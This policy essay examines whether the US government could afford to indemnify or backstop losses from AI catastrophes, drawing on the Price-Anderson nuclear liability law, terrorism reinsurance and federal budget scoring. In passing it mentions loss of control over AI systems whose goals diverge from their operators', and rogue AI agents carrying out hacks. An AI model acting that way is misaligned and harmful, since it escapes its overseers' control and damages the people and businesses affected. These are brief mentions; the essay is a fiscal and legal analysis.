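# Can a State Afford to Insure Against AI Catastrophe? Budgets, Borrowing and Liability Ceilings

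## What is proposed for AI catastrophes, and what a state promises when it insures them

When a possible disaster is too large for private insurers, governments often act as insurers of last resort by promising in advance to cover part of the losses, as the United States does for nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks. Since 2024, several researchers and policy groups have proposed a similar promise for AI catastrophes. An AI catastrophe here means an event in which an AI system causes losses greater than private insurers can pay, from tens of billions of dollars upward.

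The government can promise an indemnity, under which it pays the damages that an AI developer owes to victims. It can also promise a backstop, under which it pays losses above those that firms and insurers bear. Both expose taxpayers to losses from a private activity. Proponents explain in some detail how these schemes might make developers more careful, but they write much less about whether the state could pay.

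### Where private insurance stops

Insurers rely on pooling: many customers pay premiums, and because few suffer a loss in any one year, the premiums cover those losses. Pooling fails when one cause can harm most customers at once. AI carries this risk because thousands of businesses run on a handful of models. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write that over 80 percent of deployments depend on three model providers. Their July report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, has 37 co-authors from insurers, AI companies and universities. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents and so has a commercial interest in the market the report describes.

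*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) takes $20 billion as the upper limit of private cover, based on the largest policies that companies hold against property damage and liability claims. Single policies for airlines and nuclear operators run to the low billions of dollars, and a company that combines several might reach the low tens of billions. US property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, but that money backs all their policies, including those on houses, cars and factories.

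In the 2026 report, Trout and colleagues put the limit higher, expecting private markets to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and "virtually none" above. The gap between the two figures is smaller than it looks, because the lower one is for the cover a single company can buy, while the $50 billion is for a whole event, whose cost many insurers would share.

An AI developer today cannot buy insurance close to either amount. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites press reports that OpenAI has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Specialist AI policies for other businesses stop at $25 million to $50 million per customer, and state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80 percent of insurers'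 requests to exclude AI damages from corporate policies. After talking with insurers, Trout expected the market to fail somewhere past $500 million of catastrophe cover for a single leading developer. So if a scheme assigns the first $20 billion of a loss to "industry", the AI companies would probably have to pay most of it themselves.

Trout and colleagues worry about far larger losses, from AI-enabled bioterrorism, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and loss of control over AI systems whose goals diverge from their operators'. For scale, they cite three past events. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty software update disabled computers around the world, cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost it about $150 billion in 2026 money, and the COVID-19 pandemic about $20 trillion.

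These figures estimate harm to an economy, but an indemnity covers only the damages that the law makes a developer owe. Of the $150 billion for September 11, Trout and colleagues attribute $14 billion to loss of life and $42 billion to property. Most of the rest was lost output, as frightened consumers spent less. A $20 trillion disaster might therefore leave the guarantor with a much smaller debt. The remainder would still affect the state's budget through lower tax receipts and emergency spending.

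### The proposals

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024, revised 2025), a workshop paper, makes the most direct proposal. Every developer that trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power would have to join a federal program and pay a risk-based fee for each training run. In return, the government would indemnify the developer. Trout prefers this to reinsurance, in which the government would insure the insurers, because an indemnity lets the government act directly on the firms that create the risk.

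Trout's proposal is meant to prevent harm as well as compensate for it. A firm is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay what a court awards against it. A company worth $50 billion loses the same $50 billion whether its model does $60 billion of damage or $6 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prevent the extra harm. A fee that rises with the risk would give it a reason before any damage occurs. Trout names no dollar ceiling on what the government would pay.

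Trout argues that the state is already involved because governments cannot credibly refuse to rescue a critical industry or the victims of a major disaster. Since the government is "always implicitly exposed to such risk", it may as well collect fees and set conditions. This is persuasive, but it leaves open whether putting the promise in writing changes how much the government pays. A government that signed an indemnity owes the whole amount, to people who may be able to sue for it, whereas one that never promised anything can pay only some victims, pay late, or pay half.

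The July 2026 report proposes that the government pay only for losses above two private layers (a layer is a band of losses assigned to one payer). Private insurers would cover the first layer, and AI companies would jointly cover the second, perhaps through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The model is the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear accidents. Trout and colleagues argue that committing before a catastrophe lets the government ask for something in return, such as security requirements, disclosure or premiums, and would keep insurers from abandoning the market after a first disaster. They present this as a preliminary discussion and note that the proportions in their diagram of the layers are illustrative. *Reinsuring AI* (2025) had already proposed a similar structure, with mandatory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring losses and federal reinsurance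 for extreme ones.

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a layered backstop and introduce it in stages. The first stage would be a national incident database and a map of what insurers exclude, to establish which losses lack cover. CSIS cites the July report's rough sizes for the lower layers, about $500 million of private cover and then an industry pool in the low tens of billions, but says the order of payment matters more than the exact figures. It recommends using federal money only after industry money, so that developers and insurers keep a financial stake in preventing losses. The statute would also have to define which model failures count, how large total losses must be and which official certifies the event. Without those definitions, CSIS expects litigation over the trigger to take up the program's first decade.

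Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars whom CSIS quotes, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as one did for cyberattacks. Their evidence concerns ordinary claims, so it bears only weakly on a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars. CSIS replies that if the optimists are right, the backstop would never trigger "and thus would cost nothing". The government would pay out no cash in that case, but it would still have provided something of value. Someone who co-signs a friend's loan does the same on a much smaller scale, even if the friend repays it in full.

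Trout wrote one of these papers and led another, and CSIS takes its layer sizes from the one Trout led, so the papers are not independent support for a federal role.

### US policy in late 2026

No such scheme is law. At the end of September the White House and leading developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a joint commitment to independent audits and internal controls. The commitment has no legal force, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the result as continued self-regulation. On 6 December Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

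The administration has changed direction on AI liability within weeks. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI czar David Sacks argued in October that existing liability law would work better than new rules. On 9 October the president's AI task force warned developers of unspecified consequences if they failed to report and fix security incidents. Courts had little precedent for deciding whether the developer of a rogue model or the business using it would owe damages.

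Then on 12 November officials from the same task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next twelve months or longer, so that companies would report incidents more freely. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) cites an unnamed official's description of the meeting. The recommendation concerns action by regulators, not payments to victims on a developer's behalf.

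Some US senators want AI companies to face more liability. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described September talks on a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, went further with a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, as Graham reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). The senators pushing for liability argued that it would give companies more incentive to stop rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

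On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft "CLAIM Act" that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework on "catastrophic" AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill for state legislatures that would impose liability without a public indemnity. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. The bill would make developers of the most capable models strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, for harms such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months. Liability would be joint and several, so a victim could collect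 the whole sum from any one developer in the chain that produced the model. The bill does not cap damages, require insurance or provide public money. It would also void contracts that oblige anyone other than a frontier developer to indemnify one.

Even when liability is unlimited, victims can in practice recover only what the defendant owns. Trout estimated in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a $20 billion judgment and that several smaller developers probably could not. It is doubtful that even those four could survive a $500 billion judgment, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Victims would bear whatever the developers could not pay, unless the government chose to help.

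### What kind of promise this is

A contingent liability is a payment the state owes only if an uncertain event occurs. It is explicit if a law or contract requires the payment, and implicit if people merely expect it. Trout argues that the United States already has an implicit liability of unknown size for AI catastrophes. A backstop would make part of it explicit.

If the scheme had a ceiling, no one would have a legal duty under it to pay for losses above that total. But the pressure on the government to help victims would probably be strongest when losses exceeded the ceiling, so the government would still have an implicit liability for the excess.

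How much the state could ultimately pay depends on its fiscal capacity, the most it can raise by taxing and borrowing without defaulting or causing a surge of inflation. This amount is not listed on any balance sheet, and it varies with the tax base, interest rates and what lenders believe about the country. A catastrophe could change all three at once.

Any proposal of this kind therefore has to answer three questions:

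- How do officials count the promise? They might enter a cost in the budget and public accounts when the state makes the promise, or only when it pays.
- Would the state keep it? That takes the capacity to pay and also the will.
- Who bears the losses above the ceiling?

### A worked example

Suppose the United States adopts a scheme in which industry pays the first $20 billion of losses from an AI catastrophe and the federal government pays the next $980 billion, up to a ceiling of $1 trillion. The scheme and the probabilities below are invented. The table applies the scheme to three losses, assuming every dollar lost is a valid claim. The last column uses a US GDP of $30 trillion, the round figure in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

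| Total loss | Industry pays | Government owes | Above the ceiling | Total loss as share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $20 billion | $480 billion | nothing | 1.7% |
| $5 trillion | $20 billion | $980 billion | $4 trillion | 17% |
| $40 trillion | $20 billion | $980 billion | $39 trillion | 133% |

If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a loss that exhausts the ceiling, and no smaller federal payouts, the expected federal cost is 0.001 × $980 billion, or $0.98 billion a year. Nobody has the loss data to defend that probability. At 1 in 100 the expected cost would be $9.8 billion a year, and at 1 in 10,000 it would be $98 million. These estimates also leave out smaller losses that still reach the federal layer, such as the $500 billion loss. A separate 1-in-500 yearly chance of that loss would add $0.96 billion a year, nearly doubling the $0.98 billion estimate.

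The scheme would most likely pay nothing over thirty years, since the chance of any payout is about 3 percent. A government that recorded only cash would then report a cost of zero, and the CSIS remark about a backstop that never triggers would look right. If the scheme did pay out, the government would owe at least $980 billion, about 3.3 percent of GDP.

The ceiling limits the written promise to that 3.3 percent however large the disaster, so victims bear the losses above it. If the scheme paid every claim at the same rate, people with valid claims would receive 20 cents on the dollar after the $5 trillion loss and 2.5 cents after the $40 trillion loss. If the government instead abandoned the ceiling and covered everything above the industry layer, it would owe $4.98 trillion for the smaller loss and more than a year's GDP for the larger.

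Trout's 2024 paper mentions this limit in a footnote. The paper argues that private contributions made in advance can lower the government's financial exposure, but the footnote makes an exception for existential risks because "governments are also judgment-proof in the face of such risks". After human extinction there would be no treasury, court or claimant, so an indemnity against it is worthless as compensation. Trout's 2025 article accepts that, for such risks, the premium would in effect be a tax on a dangerous activity and the scheme would not be insurance in the usual sense. Trout applies the point only to existential risks, but a government is judgment-proof against any bill larger than its fiscal capacity. A $40 trillion loss could leave many survivors with claims the government could not pay in full.

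## The Price-Anderson Act and a nuclear promise the budget counts as free

Trout and colleagues model their AI proposal on the Price-Anderson Act, but for large reactors the Act no longer contains the government layer of coverage they propose. Nuclear companies pay for an accident up to a ceiling. Congress has pledged to act if the damage exceeds it, but the law commits no federal money.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies were reluctant to build reactors when one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not sell them enough cover. The Act limited what the industry could owe and guaranteed victims a fund up to that limit. Congress has extended it several times, and the 2024 extension lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, grant coverage to new ones until the end of 2065. A reactor stays covered for as long as it runs, so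 a plant that opens in the 2060s could still be covered in the next century.

### Two layers of industry money

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, sets out the current amounts. Each site with a reactor of at least 100 megawatts must carry the largest liability policy that insurers sell, now $500 million. Every commercial power reactor running in the United States is at least that large. If an accident does more damage than the policy covers, the owners of all these reactors pay for the excess in equal shares, including owners who had nothing to do with the accident. A reactor's share stops at about $158 million per accident, and 95 reactors are in the pool:

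- 95 × $158 million = $15.0 billion from the pool
- $15.0 billion + $0.5 billion of site insurance = $15.5 billion

A 5 percent surcharge can raise each share to $165.9 million and the total to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that.

Reactor owners would pay into the pool only after an accident. Each year they would owe at most $24.7 million per reactor, or about $2.3 billion a year across all reactors, so the pool would not pay out in full until the seventh year. In the first year victims could draw on roughly $2.8 billion, including the site policy. The yearly limit protects owners from a sudden bill, but the Congressional Research Service points out that it could also slow payments to the public.

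No American accident has drawn on the pool. The largest set of claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and came to about $71 million in today's money, well within the limit of a single site's insurance policy. Nobody knows whether 95 payments a year would arrive smoothly after a disaster that had turned the public and regulators against nuclear power.

An AI pool would have far fewer members. In the worked example, industry pays the first $20 billion. If an insurance policy covered the first $500 million, 95 companies could split the remaining $19.5 billion at about $205 million each. Ten developers would owe $1.95 billion each, which the largest could pay but some of the others probably could not.

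### What Congress has pledged above the ceiling

In 1975 Congress pledged in the Act that, if damage exceeded the ceiling, it would review the accident and take whatever action it considered necessary and appropriate to protect the public (Brown 2021, *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act*). Under stronger wording added in 1988, Congress undertakes to provide "full and prompt compensation", and the president must send it a compensation plan within 90 days after a court finds that damages may exceed the ceiling.

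But the Act does not appropriate any money for the plan or name a source of funds. Congress could approve federal money, charge the nuclear industry more, or do both. It could also approve less than the plan proposed, or fail to agree on anything.

The government originally promised, in 1957, up to $500 million in federal money on top of $60 million of private insurance, for a limit of $560 million. When Congress added the industry pool in 1975, it arranged for the federal share to shrink as the industry's share grew, and by 1982 the federal share for large reactors was zero. The NRC still signs indemnity agreements for these reactors, but federal money no longer backs them. In *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report to Congress prepared for the NRC, Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) discuss "reinstatement" of the government indemnity for large reactors as one possible reform.

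The AI proposals put a federal layer of coverage above the industry's, so they resemble the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 more than the current version. A copy of today's Act would stop at the industry's $20 billion and leave compensation for any further damage to a later vote in Congress.

### Where the federal government does owe money

The Act still creates a real federal debt in two cases. One is reactors under 100 megawatts, which do not belong to the pool. Their owners must carry between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, depending on the reactor's size and the population nearby, and the government pays for damage above the policy up to a total of $560 million. This case may soon matter more, because NuScale, which designs small reactors, has proposed plants with up to six 77-megawatt units. According to the Congressional Research Service, a single policy of up to $74 million would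 cover all six, leaving the government responsible for the next $486 million.

The other case covers contractors that run nuclear sites for the Department of Energy, including weapons plants and laboratories. The department indemnifies them for their whole liability, up to $16.6 billion per accident. It can fine contractors that break safety rules, but it cannot refuse to pay victims because of a contractor's misconduct. Brown, who wrote for a group of these contractors, reports that Congress declined in 1988 to exclude gross negligence and willful misconduct from the indemnity, and that in 2005 it rejected another attempt to make contractors more accountable. The contractors had said they would refuse to work for the department without this protection. E&E News reported that the 2024 spending package would raise the department's indemnity for accidents abroad from $500 million to $2 billion.

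| Who has the accident | Industry pays first | Federal government legally owes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor of 100 megawatts or more | up to $16.3 billion | nothing | $16.3 billion |
| Reactor under 100 megawatts with a $74 million policy | $74 million | up to $486 million | $560 million |
| Energy Department contractor | nothing | up to $16.6 billion | $16.6 billion |
| AI developer in the worked example | $20 billion | up to $980 billion | $1 trillion |

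### Why the score is zero

A bill's score is the official estimate of how it would change the federal budget. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 2983 Price-Anderson Reauthorization Act of 2001* (2001) scored extending the Act to 2017 as having no effect on the budget, mainly because any federal payment after an accident would need a new law. The office's *S. 156 A bill to amend the Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (2003) and *S. 865 Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 2005* (2005) reached the same result, and the 2005 estimate noted that the Act "does not automatically trigger any federal payments".

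That reason applies better to large reactors than to contractors. According to the 2001 estimate, the Energy Department had paid $108 million in nuclear claims over the previous 13 years. The bill would have raised the contractors' indemnity from a little over $9 billion to $10 billion, but the analysts expected no change in what the government owed, because the department already reimbursed contractors for such claims. A score measures a bill's budget effect relative to existing law, so renewing or slightly enlarging an old promise can be scored as costing nothing even when the promise is binding.

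For large reactors, the zero depends on the difference between direct spending, which a law obliges the government to make, and spending that requires a later appropriation by Congress. A 2023 Senate bill would have widened compensation for people harmed by nuclear weapons tests, uranium mining and radioactive waste. The Congressional Budget Office's *S. 2226, the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023) put the cost at $147.1 billion over ten years and counted all of it as direct spending, because the benefits come from mandatory appropriations. The figure is so large because the injuries had already happened, whereas a reactor accident may never occur. Another part of the bill shows the effect of the legal wording alone. Payments to CIA employees with certain brain injuries had depended on annual appropriations, and when the money ran short some claimants got less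 or nothing. The bill gave them a right to be paid in full, so the analysts counted the payments as direct spending.

The Congressional Budget Office applies the same rule to Price-Anderson when a bill adds to what the government legally owes. Its *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) covers a bill to support small modular reactors. The analysts expected the bill to make a new small reactor slightly more likely before 2034, which would add to the NRC's legal liability under the Act. They classed any resulting payments as direct spending and put the bill's total at a small but nonzero amount, less than $500,000 over ten years.

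No such estimate accompanied the committee reports on the latest extension. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Atomic Energy Advancement Act* (2024) backed an extension to 2065 before budget analysts had delivered an estimate, and the committee itself found that the bill created no new budget authority or entitlement. *Senate Report 118-182*, on a bill that would have extended the Act to 2045, says the committee had requested an estimate but not received one. Congress then put the 40-year extension into a spending package. The Congressional Budget Office's summary of that package mentions immigration programs and airport security fees but not nuclear liability. The reasoning used in 2001 would still produce an estimate of zero for large reactors, since the extension did not change the pledge.

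This way of scoring is reasonable because the analysts cannot know whether a future Congress would pay victims with tax money or charge the industry, and any law that spent tax money would get its own score. But that score would come after the accident, when refusing to pay would be hardest. Congress would probably label the money emergency spending, which is exempt from the usual requirement to offset new costs. No one would have weighed the cost while there was still a choice about taking on the risk.

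If a reactor accident did $500 billion of damage, the industry would pay $16.3 billion and no one would be legally assigned to pay the remaining $484 billion or so. Until Congress acted, victims would have about 3 cents for each dollar of damage, which a court would divide under the Act's rules. In the worked example, a $500 billion AI loss leaves the government owing $480 billion. Congress would face similar pressure to pay in both cases, but only the AI scheme creates a debt that budget analysts would have to count in advance. At a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of exhausting the ceiling, the AI scheme's expected cost over ten years is $9.8 billion. If the drafters replaced its federal layer with a pledge copied from Price-Anderson, the budget score would fall to zero.

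### Protection for the public or a subsidy

Supporters argue that the Act protects victims as well as companies. Without it, people harmed by an accident would have to sue a utility that could contest its responsibility for years and might go bankrupt before paying them. The Act guarantees them a fund. After a severe release, reactor owners must give up most of their legal defenses, and one federal court handles the claims. Brown adds that victims can receive emergency payments before their claims are settled. The U.S. Senate committee gave a more commercial reason for extending the Act, warning in its report that without it "licensing of advanced reactors would be imperiled".

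Critics reply that a company that does not pay for its worst accidents is receiving a subsidy, and the Congressional Budget Office agrees. In *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, part of a 2008 study of nuclear power, it valued the subsidy as the difference between the premium for full insurance and the premium for cover up to the ceiling, which was then about $10 billion. The difference was about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. The office warned that this estimate was not precise, but even a figure ten times as large would add only about 1 percent to the cost.

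At $600,000 a year for each of today's 95 reactors, the subsidy would be worth $57 million a year. Scoring it at zero is therefore a small error for nuclear power if severe accidents are as rare as the study assumed. The 2011 Fukushima accident, where damages have passed $90 billion, is a reason for some caution about that assumption. Scoring a similar promise for AI at zero would be a much larger error if AI catastrophes were more likely or more costly than nuclear accidents.

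The average cost also doesn't explain why the industry still regards the ceiling as a prerequisite for new construction. Protection worth $600,000 a year would hardly matter to a company planning a reactor that costs billions. The company cares about the accident that would destroy it, however little that accident adds to the average. AI developers might value a ceiling for the same reason, so a low estimate of its average cost would not show that they were getting little from the public.

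Until Congress votes to pay, victims of an accident at a large reactor bear the losses that the company does not have to cover. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, says the Act makes taxpayers liable for the full costs of a disaster, but for large reactors this is legally wrong, since taxpayers owe nothing before that vote. Victims cannot easily buy their own protection, because ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents. As insurers exclude AI damages too, businesses harmed by an AI catastrophe could likewise face a ceiling on what they can recover from the developer and have no cover from their own insurer.

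### Duke Power and the legal value of a pledge

In the 1970s, an environmental group, a labor union and 40 people who lived near the sites of two nuclear plants in North and South Carolina challenged the ceiling in court. They argued that the limit, then $560 million, took away their right to full damages without due process of law. A federal district judge agreed and struck it down, but the Supreme Court upheld the ceiling in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978).

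Chief Justice Warren Burger treated the limit as economic regulation, which courts overturn only if it is arbitrary or irrational. He conceded that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, because nobody could say how bad an accident might be. But experts thought the chance of damage above $560 million was extremely small, and Congress had promised to take whatever action was needed to protect the public if it happened. For these reasons, Burger found the ceiling constitutional. He also found that the guaranteed fund, the waived defenses and Congress's promise were a reasonably fair substitute for the lawsuits the Act replaced.

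So the Court gave weight to the same pledge that the budget analysts later counted as zero. The two positions are legally consistent. The Court was deciding whether Congress had acted reasonably, and a sincere commitment can help show that even if it is unenforceable. The analysts counted zero because existing law did not require a payment.

The two positions are harder to reconcile as economics. If Congress can be relied on to pay, the pledge is worth something to victims and has an expected cost to taxpayers. If it can't, taxpayers may avoid the cost, but victims gave up part of their right to sue in return for less than the Court supposed. A government that cites the pledge to defend the ceiling but omits it from the budget assumes that Congress will pay when that helps its legal case, and that it won't when that keeps the cost off the books.

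It is uncertain how much the ceiling's constitutionality depended on the pledge. Burger doubted that the Constitution required any substitute for the lost lawsuits, but left the question open because he thought the Act provided one. The low risk of a large accident and the guaranteed fund might have been enough to justify the ceiling without the pledge. Today's ceiling is easier to defend because the fund is now about 29 times the 1978 limit, without adjusting for inflation.

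Congress could try to protect AI developers in the same way, by limiting their liability and pledging to deal with losses above the limit. *Duke Power* would help defend such a law in court, but the factual case would be weaker because no body of expert estimates shows that losses above $20 billion, or even $1 trillion, are extremely unlikely. The pledge would also have to cover much larger sums. Congress could have raised the money for any reactor accident that experts were describing in 1978, but the largest loss in the worked example would exceed the ceiling by more than a year's GDP.

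## Terrorism insurance and how a budget can count the expected cost

The law requires the Treasury to pay part of insurers' losses after a terrorist attack, so budget analysts cannot score that promise at zero, as they scored Congress's pledge for large reactors. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) instead estimates the promise's average cost, counting attacks of every size and the many years without one. Since 2014, CBO has estimated that insuring businesses against terrorism will save the government money, even though the government charges insurers nothing for the cover.

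### Who pays after an attack

Insurers cut back terrorism cover sharply after September 11, and in 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) as a three-year measure to restore it. Congress has extended the program four times, most recently to the end of 2027. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to commercial customers, and the Treasury reinsures them free of charge. The Congressional Research Service briefing *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) sets out the current terms and reports that the Treasury has never certified an attack or paid a claim.

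The program applies once a year's losses pass $200 million. Each affected insurer pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its premiums for the previous year. The Treasury pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20 percent. Once total insured losses for the year reach $100 billion, nobody owes anything more under the program.

The Treasury must then recover some of its money through a charge on commercial insurance policies, including those of businesses that never bought terrorism cover. It has to collect 140 percent of the gap between what insurers have already paid and the retention amount, which is the sum that insurers and their customers are legally meant to bear in the end. The retention amount was $42.7 billion in 2022 and about $53.3 billion in 2025. If total losses are smaller than the retention amount, the gap is measured from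 total losses instead.

*How CBO Analyzes Public-Private Risk Sharing in Insurance Markets* (2022), a CBO report that InsuranceNewsNet reprinted, applies these rules to an invented attack about as costly as September 11. It causes $50.4 billion of insured losses, concentrated among a small group of insurers:

- Insurers pay $19.2 billion through their deductibles and their 20 percent share.
- The Treasury pays the other $31.2 billion.
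- The gap to recover is $42.7 billion − $19.2 billion = $23.5 billion.
- At 140 percent, the charge on policyholders comes to $32.9 billion.

The government would lose money even though the charge is larger than the Treasury's payment, because businesses that pay the charge have less income left to tax. CBO put the lost tax at 24.5 percent of the charge in 2022. That leaves about $24.8 billion of the charge, so the attack would cost the government about $6.4 billion net.

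A smaller attack would make the government a profit. If total losses stay below the retention amount, the charge is 140 percent of everything the Treasury paid. After subtracting the lost tax revenue, the government keeps about $106 for every $100 it spent.

### Averaging over every possible attack

CBO gets from these rules to a single score in four steps:

1. Analysts draw up a wide range of scenarios, which differ in how often attacks happen and how much they destroy. Some are catastrophes with a very small probability.
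2. For each scenario, they work out what the Treasury would pay and collect under the law, and in which years.
3. They multiply each scenario's payments and charges by its estimated probability and add up the results.
4. They subtract expected charges from expected payments over the ten years that a budget score normally covers.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 2 percent chance each year of an attack that costs the Treasury $10 billion and a 0.1 percent chance of one that costs $60 billion. The expected payment is 0.02 × $10 billion + 0.001 × $60 billion = $0.26 billion a year, although the Treasury would pay nothing in about 98 years out of 100.

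CBO's estimates for the actual program have moved from a cost to a saving:

| Estimate | Expected spending | Expected revenue from charges | Effect on the deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-year renewal, 2007 | $7.7 billion | about $6.7 billion | up about $1 billion |
| Six-year renewal bill, 2014 | $3.0 billion | $3.5 billion | down $0.45 billion |
| Program as renewed in 2015 | $3.1 billion | about $3.5 billion | down about $0.4 billion |
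| Projection for 2022–2032 | $5.9 billion | $6.9 billion | down $0.92 billion |
| Seven-year renewal bill, 2026 | several billion dollars | several billion dollars | down more than $1 billion |

CBO's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk*, which covers the 2007 and 2014 estimates, attributes the earlier cost to very large attacks. When losses exceed the retention amount, the Treasury can choose to recover the excess, but CBO did not expect it to. The charge was then 133 percent. If the lost tax was about a quarter of the charge, as CBO assumed in 2015, the Treasury would have recovered roughly what it paid out after smaller attacks, with no profit to offset its losses from larger ones. The 2014 bill raised the charge to 140 percent and increased the retention amount. CBO estimated that the same bill with a 100 percent charge would have cost about $900 million.

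Part of the 2014 saving arose because the ten-year budget period ended in 2024. Claims can take years to settle, and CBO expected another $330 million of payments after that year. Counting them reduces the saving from $450 million to $120 million. The 2014 bill expired when Congress adjourned, and the program lapsed for 12 days before a similar law revived it in January 2015.

The latest renewal bill would extend the program to the end of 2034. The House passed it by 373 votes to 15 on 29 June 2026 (Hemenway, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*, 2026), and in early July it was waiting for the Senate. CBO's score in the Congressional Record (2026) gives only the rough amounts in the table, and it arrived after the committee vote. Committee members had by then rejected, by 49 to 2, an amendment to cut the federal share to 70 percent and study an annual fee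 for insurers (House Committee on Financial Services, *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026*, 2026). A trade association for mutual insurers said the program had supported a quarter-century of construction "all at no cost to the taxpayers", which is true of the cash paid so far but leaves out the risk that taxpayers carried throughout.

### A saving that depends on a later tax

In *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk and Its Effects on the Budget*, CBO analysts Beider and Torregrosa (2020) described the program as a net saving for taxpayers, on average, under the law as it stood. They added that the government could lose money if lawmakers changed the charges after an attack. CBO estimates the effects of existing law, so it has to assume that the Treasury will collect the charges. But it also warns that after a very large attack lawmakers might hesitate to tax every commercial policyholder,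 especially in a weak economy.

The $0.92 billion saving projected for 2022 to 2032 depends entirely on that assumption. If the Treasury collected nothing, the saving would become a cost of $5.9 billion. In CBO's scenario of a $50.4 billion attack, the government's final cost would rise from $6.4 billion to $31.2 billion.

In *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, listed other costs that the government might choose to bear, though the law does not require it to. These include help for businesses with losses above the $100 billion cap and for victims of nuclear or biological attacks that ordinary policies exclude. CBO's estimates for the program cover neither.

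A drafter could add the same kind of charge to the AI scheme in the worked example, which would make its federal layer a saving on paper. But after a catastrophe the Treasury would have to collect 140 percent of $980 billion, or $1.37 trillion, and AI companies alone could hardly pay that. Spreading the charge over all commercial policyholders would recover the money too slowly. The policies subject to TRIA's charges brought in $314.1 billion of premiums in 2024, and the law caps the optional charge for recovering very large losses at 3 percent of premiums. That would raise about $9.4 billion a year, so recovering just the $980 billion would take roughly a century.

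### Cash, accrual and loan guarantees

Cash accounting records money in the year the government receives or pays it, while accrual accounting records the expected cost of a promise in the year the government makes it. CBO's *Cash and Accrual Measures in Federal Budgeting* explains that nearly all of the federal budget uses cash accounting. CBO's cost estimates for terrorism insurance use it too. Analysts weight the scenarios by probability and average them, but they count only the cash they expect the government to receive or pay within ten years.

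Loans and loan guarantees are the main exception. Until 1990, the budget recorded no cost for a guarantee unless the borrower defaulted. It overstated the initial cost of a direct loan by counting the whole sum as spending in the first year and the repayments as income later. Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, officials instead estimate defaults, fees and repayments over the life of the loan, convert them to today's money, and record the net cost at the start. If the government guarantees a $1 billion loan and expects to lose 3 percent of it, the budget records $30 million that year.

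The 1990 law covers credit but not insurance. If the government guaranteed an AI developer's bank loan, the budget would record an expected cost immediately. If the government promised to pay the same developer's damages after a catastrophe, the budget would record only cash as it was paid or received, although this promise could cost far more.

### The missing premium

GAO's *Budget Issues* (1997) recommended that agencies estimate the expected cost of federal insurance and publish it beside the cash figures. In testimony to a House budget task force, also titled *Budget Issues*, Irving (1998) gave the example of a program that collects $1 million in premiums in its first year and expects $3 million of losses later. The program reduces the first-year deficit by $1 million on a cash basis but costs $2 million that year, in today's money, on an accrual basis.

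Irving called that $2 million the "missing premium", the difference between the premium that would cover expected losses and the premium the government charges. A program can have a missing premium without anyone intending a subsidy, because nobody has to calculate it before voting.

Irving's main evidence came from the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when hundreds of American mortgage lenders with government-insured deposits failed. The budget recorded a cost only when officials closed a failed lender and paid its depositors. Leaving the lender open therefore kept that year's deficit lower, even though its losses kept growing. Irving reported that many analysts believed this accounting had made the crisis worse.

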